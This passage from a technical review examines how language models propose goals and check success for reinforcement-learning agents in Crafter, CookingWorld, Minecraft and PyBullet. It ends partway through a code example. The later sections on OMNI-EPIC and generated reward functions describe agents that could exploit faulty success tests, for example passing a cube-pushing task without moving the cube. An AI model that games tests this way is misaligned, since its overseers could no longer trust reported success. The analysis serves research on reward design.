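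Under both prompts, a senseless suggestion was about twice as likely as a good one to earn a reward (1.98 against 1.02, and 2.67 against 1.30). This may be partly because some good goals need preparation, such as getting a sapling before placing a plant. Repetition probably matters too. Under the first prompt, each good suggestion came up on average more than four times as often as each of the others, and an agent gains nothing from getting the suggestion "chop tree" again after it has chopped one.

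The result is similar if we count different goals instead of individual rewards. Agents earned rewards for 21 different goals, but only 10 of these were good, and six of those 10 were in the prompt's worked examples.

### Why the agents learned anyway

ELLM's agents reached about six achievements per episode even though a third of their rewards were for nonsense. The false rewards did not inflate that number, because Du and colleagues counted achievements by the game's own rules.

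Pursuing a senseless goal in Crafter only slightly reduces the value of an agent's later rewards. Du and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so delaying a reward by one step lowers its value by 1 percent. An agent standing in front of grass can spend one step on "mine grass", collect a full reward and then carry on to the trees, with all its later rewards worth 1 percent less. The goal can't be rewarded again in that episode, so the agent has no reason to stay. The loss would be larger if senseless goals took longer to reach, as they do in Housekeep, where the robot has to find an object, carry it across the room and put it down.

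By this reasoning, the 1.1 percent of rewards that went to context-insensitive goals may have done more harm per reward than the 32.4 percent that went to senseless ones. Rewarding the agent for mining grass distracts it from useful goals, while rewarding it for hitting stone with bare hands replaces the reward for a useful goal and gives it less reason to learn the real skill. No experiment tested this directly by running ELLM with Codex's suggestions and an exact check.

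The evidence from the second prompt is also limited. *Human-Centric Reward Design* (Du, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes the ELLM experiments, plots the two prompts' results over 500,000 steps, a tenth of the length of the main runs. Agents that earned more than half of their rewards for nonsense kept up over that period, but they might have fallen behind later, when the easy goals were used up and the remaining ones needed tools.

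### Captions from a trained model

The hand-written captioners rely on information from inside the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. To find out how much this matters, Du and colleagues trained a captioner for Crafter and used it in place of the hand-written one.

The captioner works in three stages. An image model called CLIP converts the pictures before and after the step into numbers. A small network combines these with the changes in the agent's inventory and in the set of objects in view. GPT-2, an early language model, then turns the result into a full sentence, such as "You built a sword out of wood" or "You just stared at the sea." Du and colleagues trained the small network on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones, drawn from three to eight wordings for each type of event.

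Unlike the hand-written captioner, this one can describe outcomes, but its sentences look much less like the goals. "You built a sword out of wood" and "make wood sword" mean the same thing but share only two words, so a strict threshold would reject the match. Du and colleagues lowered T to 0.5 for this experiment, which caused false matches.

Suppose the sentence about the sword has a similarity of 0.8 to "make wood sword" and 0.7 to "make wood pickaxe" (invented numbers). A threshold of 0.5 accepts both goals and a threshold of 0.9 rejects both. Only a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8 accepts the sword goal and rejects the pickaxe goal, and a different wording of the same event might need a different threshold. SentenceBERT measures how close two sentences are in general, and making a sword is close to making a pickaxe in most respects, but a player who needs to mine stone must have the pickaxe.

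Du and colleagues measured the check's errors with a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each event that happened and one column for each goal the check might detect. It covers 17 achievements and "do nothing". Each cell gives the probability that the check would reward the column's goal when the row's event occurred. For a perfect check, the diagonal cell for each achievement would be 1 and every other cell would be 0.

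On average, the check missed 11 percent of real achievements. It missed "chop grass" every time, which accounts for about half of that figure. If the average gives each achievement equal weight, the check missed the others only 5 or 6 percent of the time. An agent gets a sapling by chopping grass, and the people who wrote the captions mentioned the sapling instead of the grass. "You collected a sapling from the ground" was accurate but not similar enough to "chop grass" to pass. A false negative this consistent does lasting harm, because the agent needs saplings for planting and for growing food.

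False positives were common between achievements that share words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". Du and colleagues also report that when the agent chopped a tree, the check would very likely reward both "chop tree" and "chop grass". Because of the misses, the agent never received the "chop grass" reward for actually chopping grass.

The matrix treats each goal separately, while ELLM rewards only the closest match at each step. If "chop tree" and "chop grass" are both on the list, the agent should usually earn the "chop tree" reward for the first tree. The program then deletes that goal for the rest of the episode, so the agent can earn the "chop grass" reward for the second tree. ELLM is therefore most likely to reward a false match when the correct goal is missing from the list, either because the agent has already reached it or because the language model never suggested it.

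The estimates are rough because each row is based on 27 to 100 examples, with the fewest for mining iron. The examples also come from an expert agent's play, and a beginner's clumsier play might confuse the captioner in other ways.

### How far performance fell

Du and colleagues trained both ELLM and the oracle with each captioner, three runs apiece. Performance fell with the trained captioner, more for ELLM than for the oracle. They plotted the result but did not state the size of the drop, and they describe ELLM as robust overall. The version of the plot in Du's dissertation covers only about 140,000 steps, according to its axis label.

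The oracle's list contains only sensible goals, so a false match can only reward another sensible goal. ELLM's list also contains senseless goals, which a loose comparison can reward too. Faulty suggestions and a faulty check probably make each other worse, which would explain the oracle's smaller loss, but three short runs can't establish this.

There are also reasons to expect a small drop in this experiment. During training, Du and colleagues applied the captioner only to steps in which an action had succeeded. The program had already discarded the many steps in which nothing happened, where a faulty check has the most chances to reward something that didn't occur. Most of the remaining errors mistook one real achievement for another. An agent that earns the "chop grass" reward for chopping a tree has still chopped a tree, so it need not unlock fewer achievements.

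Wrong names matter more when the agent's policy takes the goal as an input, as it did in these runs. Such an agent could learn that "chop grass" means going to a tree. This mistake would barely change the average count of achievements. It would be obvious if someone asked the agent to collect water and then chop grass, one of the seven later tasks, but Du and colleagues do not report results on those tasks for agents trained with this captioner.

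The experiment also does not quite show that ELLM can work without the simulator, because the trained captioner still received the inventory and the list of visible objects, and something had to decide which actions were successful. Du and colleagues concede that writing a reward function by hand might be more efficient in some environments than training a captioner. Crafter seems to be one of them, since the game already keeps an exact count of most of the events the captioner was trained to describe. The researchers expected general-purpose captioning models to make the training unnecessary in time, and later systems do use image-based judges.

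### Conditions that read the game state

Hafner's version of Crafter gives researchers information that the agent may not see, including the number of each item in the inventory, a count of each achievement and a map of what every cell contains. That is enough to write exact success conditions. The conditions below compare the states before and after a step.

| Goal | Success condition | What it rules out |
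|---|---|---|
| Mine stone | The agent faces stone and holds a pickaxe. After the step it has one more stone, and the cell it faced no longer contains stone. | Hitting stone with bare hands; holding stone from earlier |
| Make a wood pickaxe | The agent has no wood pickaxe before the step and has one after it. | Choosing the action without wood or away from a table; making a wood sword; holding a pickaxe from earlier |
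| Defeat a zombie | The agent attacks a zombie it is facing. After the step the zombie is gone, and the game's count of defeated zombies has risen by one. | Landing one blow; the zombie walking away; the game removing the zombie |

Adding a pickaxe requirement to ELLM's rule would fix the stone-mining example, but the experimenter would have to correctly specify the tool for every material. Checking that the stone count rises requires no such knowledge, because an agent can't collect stone without the right tool. Checking for the pickaxe as well guards against mistakes in the program.

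The pickaxe condition checks for a change because tools stay in the inventory. If it only checked for a pickaxe, it would hold at every later step of the episode, and it would also reward the agent for a pickaxe it already had when it received the goal.

An object's disappearance can be weak evidence that the agent destroyed it. Zombies, for example, move at random, and Crafter adds and removes them automatically to keep their number steady. An agent could hit a zombie once and see it vanish for an unrelated reason. The count of defeated zombies shows whether the agent defeated it.

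Conditions of this kind also remove the problem with wording. If "chop grass" means that the number of saplings goes up by one, it doesn't matter whether a person would call the event chopping grass or collecting a sapling. These conditions would also have stopped the rewards for "mine grass", provided that someone defined mining as gaining a material. They would not stop every senseless reward. If the goal is to walk into lava, an exact check will confirm that the agent did it, so such goals still have to be excluded when goals are proposed.

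The drawback is that someone has to write a condition for each goal, as Pappalardo and colleagues did for their Craftax experiments. ELLM's text comparison needs no such conditions and can be applied to any phrase a language model produces. Writing conditions for the 260 actions in Du and colleagues' version of Crafter would have been tedious but possible. For an open-ended suggestion such as "build a shelter", the experimenter must first decide what counts as a shelter, including how many walls it needs.

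## Naming goals after the fact: LMA3 and exploration-first skill discovery

An experimenter can write an exact success condition only for a goal someone has already thought of, and ELLM's language model had to propose goals before the agent had acted on them. Some researchers reverse this order by having the agent act first. A language model then describes what the agent did, and the description becomes a goal for later practice. If the description is true, the goal is feasible, because the agent has just reached it.

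This is hindsight relabelling with goals in ordinary language. The most common version, as Matthews and colleagues explain, assumes a function that maps each state to the one goal it achieves. That is simple when goals are positions, because the goal achieved is wherever the agent ended up. Language goals have no ready-made function, which *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) calls the central challenge of the approach. Earlier teams trained a labelling model for one particular environment or relied on thousands of human-written descriptions.

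### LMA3

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to name goals after the agent had achieved them. ("Autotelic" agents set their own goals.) Their system, LMA3, plays CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The kitchen is identical in every episode, and each episode lasts 25 steps. The game has 143 actions, of which 30 to 50 are available at any moment.

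The language model has three roles, each with its own prompt:

- The relabeller reads the trajectory, the record of an episode's actions and observations, and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it completed each one.
- The judge, which is LMA3's success check, reads the same trajectory and decides whether the agent really achieved those goals. It also rules on the goals that the agent had been trying to reach.
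- The generator reads the previous trajectory and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has reached before. It proposes a new goal made up of two to four of them.

The generator starts only after 4,000 episodes. Until then, the program picks at random from goals that the relabeller has named and the judge has accepted.

LMA3 doesn't train a neural network to play the game. For each goal, it stores the shortest sequence of actions it has found that reaches the goal from the start of the episode. To pursue a series of subgoals, the agent plays the stored sequences one after another, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then acts at random with a preference for actions it has rarely used. This method works only because the kitchen never changes. Colas and colleagues chose this method to save money on queries, and they present LMA3 as a study of generating goals rather than of learning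 skills that generalise.

### One trajectory through the three parts

The prompts include a sample trajectory from a larger house. At step 78 the player opens an empty cupboard. The player then opens a drawer containing a knife and a fork, takes the knife, opens the trash can, visits the pantry and returns to the kitchen. It picks up a yellow potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85.

The researchers wrote a model answer to show the relabeller what to do with this trajectory:

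| Goal named | Step given | Step at which it happened |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open three containers | 81 | 81 |
| Leave and come back to the kitchen | 83 | 83 |
| Find the pantry | 84 | 82 |
| Find a knife and use it to cut a potato | 84 | 85 |

The judge's prompt includes an example answer for the same trajectory. The answer marks "Find a knife and cut a potato with it" as achieved at step 85 and "Cook a potato" as not achieved, because the player sliced the potato without cooking it.

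Once the agent has stored a way to slice a potato, the generator can include that skill in larger goals. In one published example, it proposed serving a meal of a roasted sliced potato and a fried diced apple, and split this into three subgoals: dicing and frying the apple, slicing the potato, and cooking the potato in the oven. The agent would then play three stored sequences in a row. Since each begins as if the episode had just started, the agent may reach for a knife it is already holding during the second sequence, which at best wastes some of its 25 steps.

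Two of the four step numbers in the relabeller's example answer are wrong, and the error about the potato matters more. If the program stored the actions up to step 84, it would leave out the cut, and an agent later given the goal "slice a potato" would only pick one up. The rule of keeping the shortest sequence makes this worse, because it would keep a sequence that stops one step too early over the correct one. The judge's example answer has the right step, so such errors may not have reached the agent's memory, but wrong step numbers in an example are still a poor guide for a language model.

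### Nine thousand goals

LMA3 discovered about 9,000 distinct goals in 10,000 episodes. "Distinct" here means differently worded, so "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. To measure variety in another way, Colas and colleagues grouped the goals by the stem of their first word, usually a verb, and borrowed a family of measures from ecology:

D^q = (Σₛ pₛ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pₛ is the share of goals that start with stem s. With q = 0, the formula counts the stems. As q approaches 1, it gives less weight to rare ones. If 99 percent of an agent's goals start with "cut" and 1 percent with "cook", the result is 2 with q = 0 and about 1.06 as q approaches 1. LMA3 scored higher on these measures than its reduced versions.

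The reduced versions of LMA3 show that, as with ELLM, a good part of the language model's apparent imagination came from the people who wrote the prompt. Adding the generator made only a slight difference to the variety of goals. Nearly all of its goals were recipes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the game's narrow kitchen setting. Rewriting the 11 examples in the relabeller's prompt had a larger effect. When the team replaced simple goals such as "roast a white onion" with elaborate ones such as "use the oven for the second time", the agents found a wider range of goals for the rest of training. Variety fell dramatically when the prompts no longer asked the model to reason in writing before answering.

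Colas and colleagues also tested the agents on 69 hand-written goals, such as slicing the red apple, each with an exact check. Most versions of LMA3 learned to reach a large fraction of them. The team then used the exact checks to search the agents' stored action sequences, without any more play, and the success rate rose to 98 percent for the full system and between 96 and 99 percent for the reduced versions. An agent trained on those 69 goals with exact checks reached 100 percent. So LMA3's agents had done almost everything on the list, but the relabeller's descriptions sometimes covered other things instead. Naming goals afterwards can therefore miss achievements too, though they can still be found in the stored action sequences.

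### How often the judge was wrong

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 100 trajectories by hand, 56 of them successes and 44 failures. The judge wrongly rejected 9 percent of the successes (about five) and wrongly accepted 9 percent of the failures (about four). With so few errors, both rates are rough estimates.

The harm from a 9 percent error rate depends on how often the correct answer is yes. If 80 percent of the relabeller's descriptions are true, only about 2 percent of those the judge accepts will be false. But if the judge is checking a difficult goal that the generator set in advance and that the agent reaches once in 100 episodes, it will accept about ten false successes for every real one. Naming goals after the fact therefore makes an unreliable judge's acceptances much more reliable, which may be as valuable as the promise of feasibility.

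The calculation assumes that the relabeller and the judge make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when both are the same model reading the same text. LMA3 also cannot recover from some mistakes. If the judge accepts a false success with a very short action sequence, a real success is unlikely to be short enough to replace it.

### EXIF: explore first, then write the task

*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Crafter, where every episode has a new map. Its method, EXIF, uses two language models that both play the game from text descriptions. Alice, which was GPT-4o, explores and writes the tasks. Bob, which was either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, both much smaller open models, learns from those tasks.

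In each round, Alice plays 50 episodes of up to 100 steps with no goal beyond surviving and making progress. The episodes start with random but consistent sets of items, so Alice sometimes begins with a stone pickaxe and can practise what comes after it. A rule-based program saves the last four steps whenever the agent's status, inventory or surroundings change. Alice then writes an instruction of about ten words for each segment, and Bob learns to imitate the actions when given the instruction.

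Yang and colleagues compared EXIF with a version that explores first but gets no feedback between rounds, and with a proposal-first version in which Alice invents tasks and then attempts them. They measured Bob's learned skills and his average progress. A skill counts as learned if Bob succeeds in at least five of ten attempts when told what to do and given the prerequisites, such as a stone pickaxe for mining iron. Average progress is the share of the 22 achievements that Bob unlocks in one episode, starting with nothing.

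| | Qwen: skills | Qwen: progress | Llama: skills | Llama: progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 9 | 11.6% | 7 | 11.4% |
| Proposal-first | 10 | 24.5% | 11 | 23.5% |
| Exploration-first, no feedback | 11 | 26.2% | 12 | 27.0% |
| EXIF | 15 | 30.4% | 14 | 31.9% |

The small models came close to their teacher, GPT-4o, which had 15 skills and 35.5 percent progress. Progress of 30.4 percent is between six and seven achievements per episode, far fewer than 15. This gap between the two measures shows how much the supplied prerequisites help.

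Exploring first made the training data much cleaner. Yang and colleagues counted an example as valid if its instruction was possible in the game and the actions matched it. In Crafter, 70 percent of the exploration-first examples were valid, compared with less than 30 percent of the proposal-first ones. The invalid proposal-first examples included impossible tasks, such as placing a torch in a cave, as well as sensible tasks that Alice attempted and failed. Yet with the cleaner data, Bob's progress was only 1.7 points higher for Qwen and 3.5 for Llama, differences well within the experiment's margin of error.

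### How feedback changes the next round

Feedback seems to have helped more. After each round in Crafter, Bob plays 20 episodes, and Alice reads a shortened record of them and writes one sentence of advice for its own next exploration. Early on, the advice was to practise making stone tools, and two rounds later it was to prepare materials for iron tools and stop making wooden ones. The skills in Alice's data shifted accordingly, and Bob's play changed with them. When told to make a stone sword, one version of Bob placed a table and then repeated the general interaction action, which cannot make anything. After the next round, Bob placed the table and made the sword.

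The other test was Webshop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. With Qwen as Bob, training raised the average reward from 23.2 to 42.1 without feedback and to 52.6 with the same number of examples and feedback, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The share of perfect purchases rose from 5.0 percent to 6.6 percent without feedback and 12.4 percent with it. Collecting more data without feedback brought no further improvement after the first round or two.

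Yang and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe all this as free of human intervention. In Webshop, Alice wrote its feedback after seeing attempts at 50 validation tasks, which Webshop's own reward had sorted into successes and failures. In Crafter, the prompt listed what each tool requires. The method's success with Qwen in both roles is more impressive, with results in Webshop nearly as good as with GPT-4o as Alice.

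Feedback also makes up for a weakness of naming goals afterwards: a description can't name anything the agent has never done. A relabeller given the trajectories of Hafner's random agents would occasionally have a wood pickaxe to describe, but no collected stone. LMA3's generator and EXIF's feedback both push the agent towards things it has not yet done. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts instead from a fixed task that a robot can't yet do. It relabels the robot's failed attempts with the tasks they did accomplish and trains on those, so progress carries over to the original task.

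### When the description is wrong

Naming a goal after the fact guarantees that it is feasible only if the description is true, and 30 percent of EXIF's exploration-first examples in Crafter were invalid. The labelling prompt probably contributed. Alice has to give the instruction that the agent was most likely "pursuing", and the prompt defines the interaction action as trying to interact with whatever the agent faces. If an agent strikes stone without a pickaxe just as a zombie comes into view, the program may save the segment because the surroundings changed, and Alice may label it "collect stone". This repeats ELLM's mistake of treating an attempt as a success. EXIF has no later check to catch it, because Bob learns by imitation and the label alone determines what the actions should achieve.

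Where a segment begins and ends also matters. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which builds research tools for the game, points out that a player can place a table, make a wood pickaxe and make a wood sword in three consecutive steps, so a label attached to an arbitrary stretch of play may combine all three. CrafterDojo instead cuts the record wherever the game's event captions change.

The best measurements of how often labels are wrong come from outside games. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) took failed attempts at tasks on simulated websites and had a language model write a task that each attempt did accomplish, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the relabeled attempts and ordinary successes. Human raters judged how many of the new labels were wrong.

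| Labels used | Wrong labels | Success on new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted by two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Accepted by one model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| None (ordinary successes only) | – | 17.8% |

Cleaner labels gave better results, but training on relabelled failures beat discarding the failures even when 15 percent of the labels were wrong. The difference between using one model and two is less certain, since it is based on about ten wrong labels in one sample and four in another. Ding also found that asking one model twice helped less than asking two different models, which is a reason to doubt LMA3's use of a single model as both relabeller and judge.

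These figures are for imitation, where a wrong label is one bad example among thousands. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can seek out the errors that earn it reward. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried relabelling with this kind of agent in Craftax-Classic, with no reward from the game. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, writes instructions describing what the agent did in each stretch of play, and these become goals in later episodes. The reward comes from a text comparison like ELLM's. With a low threshold, the agents learned faster at first, but they were also rewarded for partly finished tasks, which held them back later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes writes inaccurate instructions, so they add some generated by fixed rules.

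Even so, after 10 million steps their agents could complete about 10 of the 22 standard instructions at least some of the time, while every comparison agent managed fewer than four. One comparison agent was a version of ELLM that used the same language model but lacked ELLM's usual check that an action suits the object in front of the agent. Another practised the 22 instructions with the game's exact reward. It probably did badly because most of those goals were too hard for a beginner to reach even once, whereas an agent can always learn something from a goal it has just reached. The language model explains only part of the agents' success, because the prompt contained examples of some of their best new skills, including placing a table, making a wood pickaxe and defeating a zombie.

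### Reached once, or reachable again

A true description shows that the agent reached the goal once, from one starting point. This limitation didn't matter for LMA3, because its agent could replay the same actions in the same kitchen. In Craftax the agent never sees the same observation twice, so Matthews and colleagues argue that using a past state as a goal is meaningless there. They define goals as general conditions instead, such as standing next to a tree.

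Descriptions in language are often general in the same way. "Slice a yellow potato" makes sense in any kitchen that has a potato and a knife. But some descriptions depend on the world in ways that aren't clear from the wording. One goal in LMA3's prompt is to find a place from which both the laundry room and the backyard are visible. The corridor in the example is such a place, but another house may not have one. EXIF's goals can also depend on the starting inventory. "Collect iron" takes a few steps for an agent that begins beside iron with a stone pickaxe, but many preparatory steps for one that begins with nothing.

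The other problem is chance, because a goal that the agent reached once in thousands of episodes may have a success rate of one in thousands. *State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests goals before using them. A program explores a text game at random and collects the observations it reaches. It then replays each series of actions three times from the same start and keeps an observation as a goal only if all three replays reach it. A goal that a replay reaches half the time is kept with probability 0.5³, or one in eight. At 90 percent, it is kept 73 percent of the time. The agent later earns its reward when the text of an observation matches the target exactly, which avoids labeling errors by a language model.

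Lei and colleagues used this as a first stage of training for two sizes of the Qwen3 model, on household tasks in the game ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld. This stage alone raised the smaller model's success rate on ordinary ALFWorld tasks from 33.5 to 44.9 percent but lowered it in ScienceWorld from 23.6 to 21.0 percent. After further training on human-written tasks, the smaller model reached 92.0 percent in ALFWorld and 55.5 percent in ScienceWorld, compared with 86.1 and 49.6 percent without the first stage. The larger model also did better in both games when it had the first stage. Part of the advantage may come from the extra training, since the researchers did not equalise total computation.

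The three replays all start from the same configuration, so they remove lucky successes but would keep a goal that works only in one particular house. Exact matching also loses the language model's information about which outcomes a person might want, so the method treats an open drawer and a cooked meal as equally good goals.

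## Success tests written as code: Voyager, OMNI-EPIC and generated reward functions

Because language models can write programs, some researchers have asked them to supply an exact success test with each goal, instead of writing the tests by hand. This also reduces the number of queries, since a test, once written, can run at every step without another call to the model. Qi and colleagues criticise ELLM for calling its language model so often. However, a model that misunderstands a goal may write a test for something else.

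### Voyager: the proposer and the verifier

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early system in which one language model sets the goals and checks whether they were met. It plays Minecraft without training any weights. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a JavaScript program to carry it out and, in a separate call, judges whether the program worked. Programs that pass go into a library for later programs to reuse. The judge is a language model rather than a coded test, but the facts it is given come directly from the game.

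Voyager's prompt for proposing tasks lists the agent's inventory with exact counts, its equipment, the blocks near it, and its health and hunger. An inventory with raw iron, coal and a furnace makes smelting iron an obvious next task. The prompt also lists the agent's completed and failed tasks. Wang and colleagues add information to the prompt gradually, so the model sees only basic inventory items at first and the full inventory after seven completed tasks. If four versions of the program for a task fail, the task goes on the list of failures, and the model can propose it again later.

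The verifier receives the task, some general advice about it and the agent's state at the end. It outputs written reasoning, a yes or no and, after a failure, a suggestion for what to change. In the worked examples in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that it ate. Since the verifier does not see the state before the task, an agent with rotten flesh from an earlier zombie could pass without fighting. The verifier has also failed to count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Wang and colleagues describe such failures as occasional and give no error rate.

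The verifier's limits also restrict which goals can be proposed. GPT-4 could not see the screen, so the proposer's prompt rules out placing, building, planting and trading tasks. Voyager built a house and a Nether portal only when people took over the judging or broke the work into steps. The proposer still suggested some impossible goals, such as crafting a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

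Wang and colleagues measured exploration by the number of different items the agent obtained in 160 rounds of prompting. The full system obtained 63. They then removed parts of it:

- **Random tasks.** Drawing each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained reduced the count by 93 percent. Every item on the list was obtainable, so the loss came mostly from asking for things in the wrong order.
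- **No verifier.** The count fell by 73 percent. In this version GPT-4 wrote four programs for every task, even if the first one worked, so 160 rounds allowed only 40 tasks. It also lost the verifier's suggestions. The result shows the value of knowing when to move on, but says little about how accurate the verifier was.

A hand-written list of ten tasks leading to a diamond also did worse than the automatic proposer. That comparison is less informative, because a short list aimed at one item naturally produces fewer different items.

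### OMNI: learnable but boring goals

Voyager prompts a language model for tasks that are both manageable and interesting. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) separate these two requirements. They use the agent's results to estimate whether it can learn a goal, and ask a language model whether the goal is worth learning.

The estimate uses learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal. The program keeps a fast-moving average of the success rate, p_recent, and a slower one, p_gradual. Learning progress is then

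LP = | f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual) |,

where f magnifies differences between low success rates. The absolute value means that the agent also practises goals it is starting to forget. A goal that the agent has mastered, or one that it never reaches, has learning progress near zero.

Learning progress doesn't distinguish useful skills from trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. OMNI therefore shows a language model what the agent already does well and asks which other goals are interesting. OMNI then multiplies the sampling weight of each goal the model calls boring by 0.001. Suppose "collect 7 wood" has a weight of 0.2 and "make stone pickaxe" has 0.01 (invented numbers). If the model calls the first goal boring, its weight falls to 0.0002, and the agent practises making the pickaxe 50 times as often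 as collecting the wood.

OMNI was tested in a version of Crafter that removed the need to survive and kept 15 achievements as interesting goals. The test added 90 boring goals, which were repeats such as collecting between 2 and 10 pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely challenging ones. Learning progress should filter out the goals that are too hard, and the language model should filter out the repeats. OMNI did better than choosing goals uniformly or by learning progress alone.

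This test favours the method, because the experimenters had decided in advance that repeats were boring and gave the model examples of how to choose. Repeats can also be useful, since an agent that has practised collecting three pieces of wood is closer to having a table and a wood pickaxe. Zhang and colleagues prefer a language model's judgement to a hand-written formula for novelty because agents exploit such formulas.

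### OMNI-EPIC: from a sentence to an environment

OMNI chose among goals in environments that people had built. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the environment too, including its reward and success test. The tasks run in the PyBullet physics simulator. The agent controls a robot modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*, which can drive, turn and jump but cannot pick anything up.

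1. A program picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves similar ones, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed. Claude 3 Opus reads them and describes a new task.
2. The same model writes the environment in Python. The code places the objects, moves them, calculates the reward, decides when an episode ends and includes a function, get_success, that returns true or false. If the code crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
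3. GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. It can accept the task as novel, surprising, useful, fun to watch or suitably difficult. Otherwise the program discards the task.
4. A learning algorithm, DreamerV3, trains an agent for 2 million steps, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an earlier agent learned.
5. The program runs get_success. If the agent has failed, a language model revises the environment once, perhaps by making it simpler, and training starts again. After another failure, the task enters the archive as failed.

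The archive of failures changed what the model proposed. In one run, an agent could not learn to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks did not involve pushing. After an agent failed an obstacle course, the next course had fewer obstacles. By the system's own tests, agents in that run learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. When Faldor and colleagues hid the failures from the model, it proposed similar tasks again and agents learned only 7.

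In another variant, whose prompt had no instructions about learnability, agents learned none of the tasks. That prompt also called for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder. Each of these variants was run only once.

Feedback from training seems to matter even when the prompt states the robot's limits. The best-known OMNI-EPIC tasks, such as serving tables in a busy restaurant, come from a 200-iteration run in which the team trained no agents and assumed that every task would succeed. The standard prompt forbids tasks that involve lifting or carrying, yet the restaurant task requires the robot to collect and stack dishes. Because no agents attempted such tasks, the model received no feedback that they were impossible.

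### Are the tasks any good?

In a comparison with three runs per method, OMNI-EPIC's archive became less diverse when the interestingness check was removed. To measure quality as well as variety, Faldor and colleagues counted the learned tasks that a language model considered interesting compared with earlier ones. All of the learned tasks qualified, but this is weak evidence of quality because a language model had already screened each task using a similar question. The paper's human study covers success detection, so it doesn't independently check whether the tasks are worth learning.

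Outside researchers were interested but saw limits. In Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford objects that such a system is not truly open-ended, because its language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University calls language models "super normie", but suggests that this may help them find tasks that are new without being too strange. Togelius's point seems more relevant to choosing what a robot should practise next, since even an ordinary task can teach the robot something.

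### Do the tests measure the task?

OMNI-EPIC separates the reward from the success test. The reward can include hints that speed up learning, such as points for getting closer to an object, while get_success only checks whether the trained agent has learned the task. Faldor and colleagues argue that this makes the test less susceptible to reward hacking, since the test does not affect how the agent learns. The separation helps if the mistake is only in the test, but the same model writes both functions together and can make the same mistake in both.

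The published code contains several tests that are easier to pass than the tasks they are supposed to check.

| Task | What the code checks | What could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube into a target zone | The robot is within 3 metres of the zone's centre | Driving into the zone without the cube |
| Climb on a box and jump onto a wall | The robot is touching the wall | Driving around the box and bumping into the wall |
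| Knock over a tower until no block rests on another | The highest and lowest blocks differ in height by at most one block | Leaving one block on top of another |
| Pick up debris, put it in the right bins and return | Each piece has touched the robot and then the right bin, and the robot is near its start | Pushing the debris against the outside of the bins |

The last task, which comes from the run without trained agents, also shows how code can hide an impossible goal. The robot cannot pick anything up, but the program counts touching a piece of debris as picking it up, so the goal becomes possible only because its meaning has changed.

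The cube task is the clearest failure of the separation between reward and test. Its get_success function measures the robot's distance to an object instead of the cube's distance to the zone. The reward has the same error, and it adds 5 points for every step the robot spends inside the zone. An agent could therefore learn to ignore the cube and still pass get_success. The code runs without crashing, so the repair step has no error message to act on. The previous task in the run is almost identical, but its code measures the right distance.

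To check the tests' accuracy, Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to read task descriptions, watch videos of the robot and decide whether it had succeeded. Their answers agreed with get_success 72.7 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance. In the run described above, the tests accepted 16 of the 22 tasks on which agents trained, and if people had accepted the same share at random, the two would have agreed about 60 percent of the time. The figure of 72.7 percent also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. A false positive adds an unlearned skill to the archive, where later agents may start from it, while a false negative steers the model away from a kind of task that the robot can do.

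In a comparison of this system's agents on 25 tasks, those that continued from an earlier policy had a median success rate of 63.2 percent, compared with 36.8 percent for those trained from scratch. Wrongly archived skills might reduce that advantage, though the experiment did not measure this.

### Goals that are reward functions

Pourcel and colleagues (2024), in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, also have a language model write goals as code, but they train one general agent on all of them instead of a specialist for each. The model writes each goal as a reward function, using estimates of how difficult and how learnable goals are. The agent practises the goals on which it is making the most learning progress. In preliminary experiments, this produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to the same kind of agent.

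More learnable goals are an improvement only if the code correctly tests for the intended goals. When the generated code is itself the reward, training rewards the agent for exploiting any loophole in it. Measuring learning progress does not reveal the loophole, because an agent can steadily improve at passing a faulty test. For example, a faulty cube task that only requires driving into a zone is easier to learn than the correct version, so it would count as a learnable goal while the correct version might not. OMNI-EPIC's count of learned tasks could also include faulty tasks like this.

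### An example: build a bridge and cross it

Suppose a robot like OMNI-EPIC's starts on a raised platform with a long plank. A narrow gap separates it from another platform, and there is flat ground below. The robot can push the plank across the gap and drive over it. A language model asked to test "build a bridge and cross it" might write this simplified Python:

```python
def get_success(self):
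    bridge_built = (touching(plank, near_platform)
                    and touching(plank, far_platform))
    robot_across = robot.x > gap_end
    return bridge_built and robot_across
```

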